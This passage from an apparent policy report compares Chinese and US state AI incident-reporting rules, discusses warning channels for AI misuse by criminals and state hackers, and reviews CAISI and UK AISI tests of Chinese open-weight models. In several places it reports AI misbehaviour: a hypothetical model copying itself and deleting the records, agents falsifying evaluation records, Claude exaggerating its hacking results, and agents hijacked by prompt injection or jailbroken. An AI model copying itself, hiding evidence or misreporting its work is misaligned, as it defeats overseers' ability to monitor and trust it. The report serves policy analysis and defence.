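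The measures sort incidents into four levels, and operators must report the top three. The table gives some of the criteria listed in *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (Yang, 2025). An incident needs to meet only one of them to qualify.

| Level | Direct economic loss | People whose personal data leaks | Failure of critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively major | Over 5 million yuan | Over 1 million | Over 10 minutes |
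| Major | Over 20 million yuan | Over 10 million | Over 1 hour |
| Particularly major | Over 100 million yuan | 100 million or more | Over 6 hours |

These thresholds are high for the incidents an AI channel might handle. If an American test agent altered 300 container bookings at Ningbo, the cost might be far below 5 million yuan (about $700,000). As long as the port kept running, its managers might have no duty to tell anyone. The two governments could agree to notify each other whenever an agent enters a system without permission, but Beijing would be promising to report incidents that its own rules let companies keep to themselves.

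### A Hangzhou agent in Chengdu and in Long Beach

Suppose that a company in Hangzhou is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets into the order system of a freight company in Chengdu, in Sichuan province. The freight company finds that the muddled orders will cost it 30 million yuan, which makes the incident major. The measures would allow these times:

- 9 a.m.: Staff at the freight company notice the damage.
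- 1 p.m.: The company must have told Sichuan's provincial cyberspace office.
- 2 p.m.: The provincial office must have told the national Cyberspace Administration. It also informs other departments in the province.
- Within 72 hours of the first report: The company adds the cause and likely further effects, if it could not establish them at once.
- Within 30 days: The company sends a full account of the cause, the damage, who was responsible and what it has changed.

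The measures do not specify when the four hours begin. Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* suggests that they probably run from when the operator becomes aware of the incident. The later deadlines are also uncertain. The 72 hours come from the official reporting form that Yang translates, while CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an English version of the measures, gives 24 hours. That version also starts the 30 days when the incident is over, not when it happens.

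Reporting deadlines are shorter for critical infrastructure. If the agent had caused a major failure at a power grid, the operator would have had until 10 a.m. to tell the police and its sector's regulator. The regulator would then have had half an hour to tell the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security. A central government agency has two hours to report an incident to its own cyberspace office, which has one more hour to report a major incident to the national authority.

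The system is well suited to quick notifications. The first report needs only the organisation's name, the systems affected, the time and place, the damage, and the operator's response. An operator that took reasonable precautions and reports on time may escape punishment, but one that delays reporting or hides an incident with serious consequences faces heavier penalties.

Still, the freight company in Chengdu can report only what it knows. Its engineers may find the agent's path without learning who was running it. The logs that would identify the agent are in Hangzhou, at a company whose network is working normally. If the loss had been 10 million yuan instead of 30 million, the incident would have been classed as only "relatively major", and the published procedure sets no deadline for a provincial office to report such an incident to Beijing.

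Now suppose that the freight company is in Long Beach, California. The Hangzhou company probably has no duty to report, because no network in China was damaged and many of the severity criteria are based on effects on Chinese provinces, government websites and infrastructure. But the measures' definition of an incident does not expressly require the damaged network to be in China, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to report anyway. The company must also tell the police about suspected crimes, so it would have to decide whether its agent's intrusion might be one.

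Washington would most want to hear about the Long Beach intrusion, but Beijing could easily be unaware of it. A promise by Beijing to notify foreign governments would help only if Chinese developers also had to report what their systems did abroad.

### Software flaws and the security services

China has separate rules for reporting software flaws, which intrusions often exploit. Since 1 September 2021, makers of software and network equipment have had to report flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The rules encourage, but do not require, others who find flaws to report them.

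They also forbid people to give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's maker. If the Hangzhou company's agent had used a flaw in American freight software, the company could tell the software's maker but not CAISI or another American port that used the software. A warning to the US government would have to come from the Chinese government, and secrecy rules might delay it further.

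Critics say these rules pass software flaws to China's hackers as well as its defenders. The rules direct the ministry to share reported flaws with CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, and with a centre under the Ministry of Public Security. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, traced a link from CNCERT's partners to an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft had reported in 2022 that state-linked hackers in China were using more flaws that were previously unknown, and said the new rules were a likely reason.

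This is good evidence that intelligence officers can obtain the reports, but weaker evidence that they have used them in attacks, because the number of attacks could have risen for other reasons. Proving such use would require tracing a particular flaw from a company's report to a hacker's program.

The measures send reports of cyber incidents involving critical infrastructure straight to the police, so critics do not need to trace a hidden link. A complete report includes the attacker's route and any existing vulnerabilities. American officials should therefore assume that a flaw they describe to Beijing may reach people who would exploit it, which is another reason to leave the flaw out of a notice until the maker has fixed it.

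Chinese officials can make a similar objection, because American intelligence officials are also helping to shape the rules for reporting incidents.

### Dangerous behaviour that China may not hear about

Suppose the Hangzhou company sees a new model copy itself to a second machine during a test and delete the records of the copying. The test network is sealed, so nobody outside is affected. Other developers would want to know, but losing a few test records costs far less than 5 million yuan. The vulnerability rules also fit poorly, because a tendency to hide evidence is not a software flaw that the maker can simply patch.

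China's AI-specific rules do not clearly fill the gap. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to report illegal content and users' illegal activities to the authorities. The measures apply to services offered to the public in China, so they do not cover a model still in the laboratory. A company must complete a security assessment and register before launching a service that could influence public opinion, but it may do so months after the test. The assessment also focuses heavily on the model's responses to users.

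The revised Cybersecurity Law does not add a duty to report. China's legislature adopted it on 28 October 2025, according to *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from JETRO, Japan's trade-promotion agency. The law came into force on 1 January 2026. Its article on AI commits the state to support research and strengthen risk monitoring, but this is a statement of principle and does not specify what companies must report.

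The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies released in September 2025, comes closer to covering the Hangzhou case. It treats loss of control over AI as a risk and encourages organisations to share information about threats. But it is guidance, so a regulator could not punish a company under the framework for keeping the failed test to itself.

Chinese officials could still learn about the test informally by questioning a company that needs their approval for its next product. They might learn a good deal this way, but if they reported nothing to the United States, US officials could not tell whether nothing had happened or Chinese officials had not asked.

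### What three American states require

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A cluster of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly the limit in November's export rule, would need more than four years at full speed to perform that many operations.

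These developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives four kinds:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and the result is death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaped control.
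- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Under this law's definition, a developer would not have to report a foreign spy's theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody was hurt. Anthropic would not have to report the 20 visa applications that its model filed, nor would OpenAI have to report its agent's visit to Australia's Medicare portal, unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

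Even the attack on Hugging Face is a doubtful case. Nobody died, and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified some of the records it evaluated, and a regulator might see this as an attempt to defeat OpenAI's monitoring. The test was meant to provoke hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not protect the company. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to understand a scoring program and had not materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

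The exception for tests has a sensible purpose, since developers would have less reason to test whether a model will lie if they had to report every positive result to the state. But it means that two companies could see the same behaviour and only one would have to report it. For example, a developer might have to report that a model switched off its monitoring during ordinary coding work, but not that it did so in a test for that behaviour.

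The state could also learn of such a result through developers' risk summaries. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. A summary might describe the failed test, but it would arrive too late to serve as a warning and need not describe every result.

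New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Under the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company could not delay reporting simply by refusing to reach a conclusion.

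New York's law covers models that operate even partly in the state, wherever their developers are based. A Chinese developer whose model was large enough and ran there could have to report incidents to the state. This might occasionally give American officials information that the Chinese government lacked, though the requirement would be hard to enforce against a company with no office in the United States.

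Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in early July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, large developers must also hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. An audit could reveal that a company's reporting procedure does not work.

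Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three state laws effectively set a national standard, since frontier developers will offer their models in all three states. That is probably right for large American companies, which would find it awkward to maintain a separate safety system for each state. The fines are modest, however. A first violation costs a large developer at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

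The table compares China's incident measures with the three state laws.

| | China | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Network operators, usually the victim | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| What | Damage to networks or data at the top three levels | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | Critical safety incidents |
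| To whom | Provincial cyberspace office; for critical infrastructure, sector regulator and police | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| How fast | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
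| What others can read | The measures require no publication | Anonymised annual report to the governor and legislature, from January 2027 | Anonymised annual report to the governor and legislative leaders, from January 2028 | Redacted audit reports, which concern compliance |

California and New York exempt individual incident reports from their public-records laws. California's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's official register, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The annual report could give outsiders their first indication of how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. A very low number would be hard to interpret because the law's definition of an incident excludes so much.

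Military incidents may fall outside both countries' systems. The California and New York definitions of catastrophic risk exclude lawful activities of the federal government, and China handles cyber incidents that involve state secrets under separate rules. Any report of an AI failure in either country's armed forces would have to come through military or other official channels.

### From a state office to Beijing

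No general US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies developing the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, which would have covered some dangerous behaviour found only in testing. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Other federal arrangements cover parts of the problem. A 2022 law directs CISA to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. Like the Chinese measures, the law relies on victims to report, and they may not know that an AI agent was involved. Anthropic's promise in June to report malicious activity binds only Anthropic, and the September safety accord is voluntary.

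Suppose a developer in San Francisco discovers a critical safety incident on 1 March 2027, and its agent has also damaged a system in Shanghai. The developer would have to report to New York and Illinois by 4 March, if their laws applied, and to California by 16 March. Neither the California nor the New York law requires the state to tell the federal government. California "may" send it the report after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's office has discretion to pass the report to other government bodies. Neither law sets a deadline for sharing the report or names a federal office to receive it.

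A state official who wanted to report an incident to the federal government would have to choose between CAISI, CISA and Clayton's Super Intelligence Force. Whoever received the report would then have to get it to the people running the channel with China. The official might reasonably hesitate to send it, since by law she is supposed to weigh national security and the report could end up in Beijing.

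The state laws offer a way to shorten this route. California and New York can both recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer could then follow it instead of the state rules. New York would still require a copy of the report at the same time. If Clayton's force recommended a federal reporting duty and the federal government adopted it, a company could satisfy both states with one federal report, copied to New York.

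Federal policy could also weaken incident reporting. Government Technology reported in December 2025 that a new executive order was intended to limit states' power to regulate AI and put federal broadband money at risk for states that did not comply. Companies have a fair complaint about duplicate rules, as the gap between the 72-hour and 15-day deadlines shows. But if the administration removed the state duties before creating a federal one, no law would require developers to report such incidents to any American government.

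A federal copy of the state laws would not be enough for the channel either, because it would use the same narrow definition. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, so a broader duty might meet little resistance. Washington could require developers to tell the government within 72 hours of learning that their system had entered or damaged someone else's network in any country without permission. Beijing could impose the same duty on Chinese developers through the reporting line it already runs.

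## Misuse by criminals and terrorists, and the problem of state hackers

Misuse by non-state actors looks like the easiest kind of incident for Washington and Beijing to discuss. Even if both governments made their developers report escaped agents, sharing those reports would mean admitting to the other government that one of their own companies had failed. A warning about a criminal gang requires no such admission, because the gang is to blame. Both countries are also targets, since a gang that steals customer records for ransom has little reason to care which country the customers live in. The warning can also omit almost everything about the AI model, because a bank can block thieves on its network without knowing how their model works.

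Treasury Secretary Bessent has wanted to discuss misuse by criminals and terrorists from the start. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying in May that the two governments would set up a protocol to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Government officials were worried at the time that criminals or terrorists would use Anthropic's Mythos model to disrupt financial markets, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* (2026). In September, after 12 hours of talks with He Lifeng in New York, Bessent listed the spread of cyber and biological weapons to such groups among the threats that needed shared protocols, according to a report by the Turkish state agency Anadolu in Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*.

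His May aim was narrower than his September one. A government can work alone to keep a model away from criminals by pressing its developers to guard the model and check their customers, but it needs a channel to warn another country that criminals are already using one.

Paul Triolo has proposed a crisis mechanism with red lines on issues including the use of AI by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious for now, but suggest that the two sides might promise to contact each other outside scheduled meetings when something urgent happens. Such a promise would be enough for one side to warn the other about a criminal gang.

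### Two campaigns from 2025

Anthropic disclosed two hacking campaigns in 2025 that Washington would have had to handle very differently. In August it reported that a cybercriminal had used Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. The campaign affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, health-care providers, emergency services and religious institutions, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. Ransomware gangs usually lock their victims' files, but this criminal did not.

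Anthropic banned the accounts and gave technical indicators to its partners. It published the sectors targeted, the size of the demands and simulated versions of the ransom notes, but did not name the victims or the criminal.

Washington could have passed nearly all of this to Beijing the same day. A list of victims would have been awkward to share, because the stolen files included a defence contractor's documents and material covered by US arms-export rules. Chinese intelligence would have learned from the list which contractor had lost its files to somebody who might be willing to sell them.

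In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a group it calls GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms only a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also exaggerated its results, sometimes claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work.

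Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September. Over the next ten days it banned accounts, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It published its report about two months after detecting the campaign. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out that the report did not explain how Anthropic had discovered the attack or identified the hackers, and did not name the targets.

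The day after publication, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs to respond. The spokesman, Lin Jian, said that he was not familiar with the details but dismissed such accusations as groundless. He added that China opposed hacking and rejected smears made "under the pretext of cybersecurity". The exchange is the last in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025).

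Lin had a point about the evidence, because readers of the report cannot check Anthropic's grounds for its attribution. Those grounds may well have been good, and the company had a sound reason to withhold them, since publishing them would have shown the hackers which mistakes to avoid next time.

Chinese officials also accuse the United States of hacking. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the American NSA of using 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons" to hack the centre that keeps China's standard time. The ministry said it had evidence but included none in its public post, according to Fortune (2025).

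### Criminal and state campaigns in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The clearest criminal case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment-card records. They also reached an airline's systems, which held records on tens of millions of passengers, and broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Such software companies often have customers in both the United States and China, so both governments would want to be warned of an attack like this.

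The clearest case of state hacking involves Russia. A group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service, targeted more than 20 organisations. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of drone parts, but the group also targeted maritime agencies in Asia. The United States would hesitate to tell China about this campaign, even though neither country was to blame for it. China and Russia are close, and if China passed the warning on, Russia would learn which of its operations the Americans had found.

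The case closest to terrorism in the report is an engineering cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The cell test-fired one guided rocket, but the test seems to have failed. The United States lists the Houthis, who control most of northern Yemen, as a terrorist organisation, but Anthropic did not link the cell to them. China would have an interest in a warning because its trade with Europe passes the Yemeni coast.

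### Telling criminals from state hackers

The Russian spies and the ShinyHunters affiliates worked in similar ways. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it and a crude one as the work of amateurs or petty criminals, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable guide, because AI gives small groups abilities that used to require a team of specialists.

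Stolen keys to AI services also make it harder to identify an attacker, because whatever the thief does appears to come from the key's owner. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties entirely on stolen keys. If the keys had belonged to the overseas office of a Chinese company, the first evidence would have pointed to China.

The hardest case to classify in Anthropic's September report is a group of Chinese-speaking operators who may have been spies, criminals, or students building a portfolio. They probably live in Changsha, in southern China. Two of them are undergraduates. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. The group targeted about 50 organisations, including foreign governments, and collected material that matched the priorities of state intelligence, which suggests espionage.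 But Anthropic also reports that the group focused its hands-on intrusions exclusively on victims in China, which would be unusual for Chinese spies. Anthropic does not reconcile this with its account of the group retrieving citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency.

Some hackers work both for a state and for themselves. In March 2025 the United States indicted 12 Chinese nationals over a series of attacks. Prosecutors alleged that employees of one private company hacked some targets at the request of Chinese security agencies and others on their own initiative, then tried to sell the results to those agencies. China called the accusations groundless and described the United States as the leading "hacking empire", according to Xinhua's *China rejects US groundless accusations on cyberattack* (2025). Ordinary fraud can also serve a state. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes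 North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities, and whose wages went to their government's weapons programmes.

American agencies have also made accusations that stop short of alleging state control. Their September advisory on distillation claimed that Chinese developers had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", as La Nación (2026) reports. Awareness could mean anything from approving the activity to having been sent a report about it. If the two governments agreed to exchange warnings only about non-state actors, they would probably disagree about whether such a case counted.

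Naming a culprit in a warning also tends to start an argument about the accusation. In August 2025 the United States and its allies issued an advisory to help network operators find intruders from a long hacking campaign known as Salt Typhoon. The advisory named three Chinese entities. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025), but addressed only the accusation, which it treated as politically motivated disinformation.

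### What a warning tells the hackers

Suppose Washington had sent Beijing a notice about GTG-1002 in September 2025, while Anthropic was still tracing the accounts. If Anthropic was right about the sponsor, the notice would have gone to the hackers' employer, who could have told them to cover their tracks. A notice that mistook the group for criminals would have been even more useful to Beijing, because it would have revealed that the Americans had found the operation and misjudged it. But if Anthropic was wrong and the group was a criminal gang, withholding the notice would have left Chinese companies exposed to the gang. Officials would have had to decide whether to send the notice before they knew whether the hackers worked for the state.

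Washington could reduce the risk by waiting until the developer has closed the hackers' accounts. Hackers who lose their accounts know that someone has detected them, so they would learn little more from a notice limited to the same activity. In the GTG-1002 case, waiting would have delayed the notice by about ten days. By mid-November, Beijing could read a 13-page report on Anthropic's website.

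Sending notices only about criminals would soon reveal Washington's suspicions. If a campaign that had hit Chinese companies became public and no notice had arrived, Beijing could guess that the Americans blamed China. It would be safer to apply the same rule to every campaign, whoever seemed responsible, and to send a notice once the accounts were closed and the other country had victims to protect.

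### What a misuse warning should contain

Information is worth sending only if a potential victim needs it, and the hackers should already know that the sender has it. The table applies this test to an invented notice about a campaign like the one by the ShinyHunters affiliates.

| Subject | Include | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | "Intruders copy customer data and threaten to publish it." | Working attack code |
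| Actor | "They demand money. We have not established who they are." | Names, nationality, suspected employer |
| Victims | "Software suppliers, an airline and an energy company." | Company names, unless the companies agree |
| AI model | "They used a commercial AI service, which has closed their accounts." | The requests that got past the model's safeguards |
| Traces | Internet addresses and files from the closed accounts | How the developer spotted the accounts |
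| Software flaws | Flaws for which the maker has issued a fix | Flaws that are still open |
| Request | "Have Chinese companies seen the same traces?" | A demand for the names of suspects |

The entry identifying the actor would cause the most disagreement. Police want to make an arrest, and a notice that names no one gives them little to work with. But a request for evidence against a suspect can go through the police and the courts, who can ask what the suspect is accused of and what will happen to him. A duty officer handling an urgent notice has no time to ask those questions.

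Leaving out names also avoids an argument over who counts as a terrorist. In 2020 the US State Department removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, from one of its terrorism lists. Beijing objected, and still treats the group as terrorist. If the channel carried names, Chinese officials could use it to ask about exiles whom Washington regards as peaceful dissidents. The two governments could exchange a notice describing an attack on a power company without agreeing on what to call the attackers.

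The traces lose their value quickly. The Russian group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and rebuild any program the products caught, so a list of suspicious files could be out of date soon after it arrived. Internet addresses and files need to be shared within hours of the accounts' closure. The notice should also describe how the intruders behave, which is harder for them to change.

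The number of cases would also have to stay manageable. Anthropic alone banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of those cases would not justify a message between governments. Washington could reserve the channel for campaigns that had reached victims in China or were likely to, and leave the rest to the companies' own reports.

Beijing could offer information from victims in return. American developers see what hackers ask a model to do, but they often cannot see what happened inside the victim's network. Chinese authorities receive reports from victims, at least when the damage is large enough. In the Changsha case, Anthropic had the operators' side of the intrusions, and the Chinese companies they broke into had the rest. A short notice with a few addresses could have let Chinese authorities match the two without an American official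 naming any student.

### Biological and chemical misuse

Washington and Beijing have an even stronger shared interest in stopping a terrorist from making a biological or chemical weapon. A contagious disease released in one country could reach the other within days, and both governments have joined the treaties that ban such weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander include AI help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons in their short list of risks that the two countries' experts could discuss as technical problems.

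The details of the hazard are themselves dangerous. A software flaw usually becomes much less useful to attackers once the software's maker has issued a fix. Nobody can issue a fix for a method of making a biological virus more harmful, so a notice that carelessly described one would remain dangerous for years, whoever held it.

Anthropic faced this problem in its September report, which describes five cases of worrying biological research, three involving viruses and two involving venoms or toxins. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries, along with most of the technical detail. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that any of them meant harm.

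These cases are also a poor fit for a channel about terrorists, because several of the projects had state support and one involved work planned at a military institute. The users had bypassed Anthropic's ban on access from certain countries, including China, but Anthropic did not say which countries were involved. If one of the laboratories were Chinese, a notice to Beijing would amount to an accusation against the Chinese state, even though the scientists might only have been trying to make a vaccine.

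Intent is harder to judge in biology than in hacking. Somebody who steals an airline's passenger records has broken the law whatever the motive, but the same biology experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon, and even the scientists doing it may not know which it is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research. False alarms are also likely. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

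A notice makes most sense when a person with no laboratory, licence or plausible reason is trying to get something dangerous. It can then name the type of person and the material without describing a method. For example, Washington might write: "A private individual in Ohio has asked an AI model for help with a chemical weapon and has ordered a Schedule 2 chemical from a supplier in Jiangsu. Please stop the shipment." Chinese customs officers could act on this the same afternoon. Readers would learn nothing from it about making a weapon, because the schedules are public lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which both governments already use.

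The Biological Weapons Convention has no such list. The two governments would have to agree on one, perhaps by combining the pathogen lists each already uses to control research and exports. A notice could then refer to an entry or a broad group, such as "a virus on list A", without describing the experiment.

A similar notice could help developers. In one of Anthropic's cases, a platform for researchers took requests that Claude would refuse and sent them to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic shared its findings with the affected companies. If a would-be terrorist sent such requests to a Chinese model, the US government could tell the Chinese government which type of material the person was asking about, and the Chinese government could alert its developers. Neither government would need to pass on the requests themselves.

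This approach works less well for new substances. In Anthropic's two cases on venoms and toxins, the researchers used AI to redesign or optimise molecules, and no list can include a molecule that nobody has made. Even a report that a particular design looked promising could point others towards it. The sender might then have to say in writing only that somebody had tried to design a new toxin, and ask for a meeting. A few scientists whom both governments had cleared in advance could discuss the rest in person, without exchanging documents.

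## Public tests of each other's open-weight models

American officials need no incident channel and no permission from Beijing to test a Chinese open-weight model and publish what they find.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running the model on cloud servers it controlled, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Because CAISI did not use Z.ai's online service, the company could not watch the testers' requests or close their account. The testers first repeated two tests whose results Z.ai had published, to check that they had set the model up properly. They could then attack it as often as they liked. Anyone with enough chips can run the same weights and check the results of the public tests.

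The developer of a closed model can ban such a tester, or change the model overnight so that a failure disappears.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. NIST reported the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

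The most useful results for an engineer concern agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an agent by prompt injection. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise her emails, one of which contains an instruction to send her password to a stranger. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and sent out users' login details.

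CAISI also asked the models for help with plainly malicious tasks. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

In the third set of tests, according to iHLS, CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The rates were fairly low. V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3% for the American models, according to Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025). This result would not be useful in an incident channel, because Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and Beijing would probably regard many of these answers as correct.

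The design limits what the other results can prove. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself, so it measured what a company gets when it installs the model on its own machines. DeepSeek's app might add filters that would block some attacks. Some of the benchmarks were private, which stops developers from training their models on the answers but also stops outsiders from repeating the tests. The twelvefold figure is only a ratio, so it could reflect rates of 1% and 12% or rates of 8% and 96%.

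### Later American and British tests

By August 2026 CAISI had published four more evaluations of Chinese open-weight models. Its December 2025 evaluation covered Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, and CAISI (2026) covered DeepSeek V4 Pro. The report on GLM-5.2 followed in July. Later that month, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

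| Model | What the testers measured | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, political content | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost | About eight months behind the best American models. |
| GLM-5.2 | Capability, hijacking, safeguards | Cyber skills like those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Mixed safeguards. |
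| Kimi K3 | Cyber skills | Better than GLM-5.2 and well below the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. |

The evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro would be little help to a developer looking for a safety flaw to fix, because they mostly rank the models by ability. The assessment of GLM-5.2 is much more helpful. CAISI planted hijacking instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, using the best of 31 publicly known attacks in each case, and none worked. When CAISI used an automated system to devise new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models.

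GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for hacking help, even when CAISI used a jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten requests to build a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw). Z.ai could learn from this that its safeguards react more to malicious wording than to the work itself. In biology, the model answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models.

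CAISI's comparison of safeguards was not quite even. It tested the American models with any extra filters their developers had added to the public versions, but tested GLM-5.2 without anything Z.ai might add to its own service. That is the right comparison for someone who downloads the weights, because they get no such filters. They can also remove the model's tendency to refuse requests, so CAISI's results show the least that a determined criminal could get from it.

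UK AISI focused more on how much time defenders have. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. In a simulated company network called The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. A complete attack on that network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

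These figures are consistent with CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 Pro, which averages cyber tasks with mathematics, science, software and abstract reasoning. UK AISI treats its results from simulated networks as weaker evidence because it used few networks and could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The networks are also easier targets than well-defended real ones because they have no active defenders and models are not penalized for setting off alerts. UK AISI also warned that open models may not repeat the jump in ability that closed models such as Mythos Preview made in April 2026.

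Still, both governments can use the gap to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare. If an incident shows that a closed American model can carry out a new kind of attack, Chinese and American banks may have only a few months before anyone can download a model with the same ability. The cost would deter few attackers. UK AISI estimated that a full run on the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5. In the joint test published on 23 July, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

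### Chinese tests

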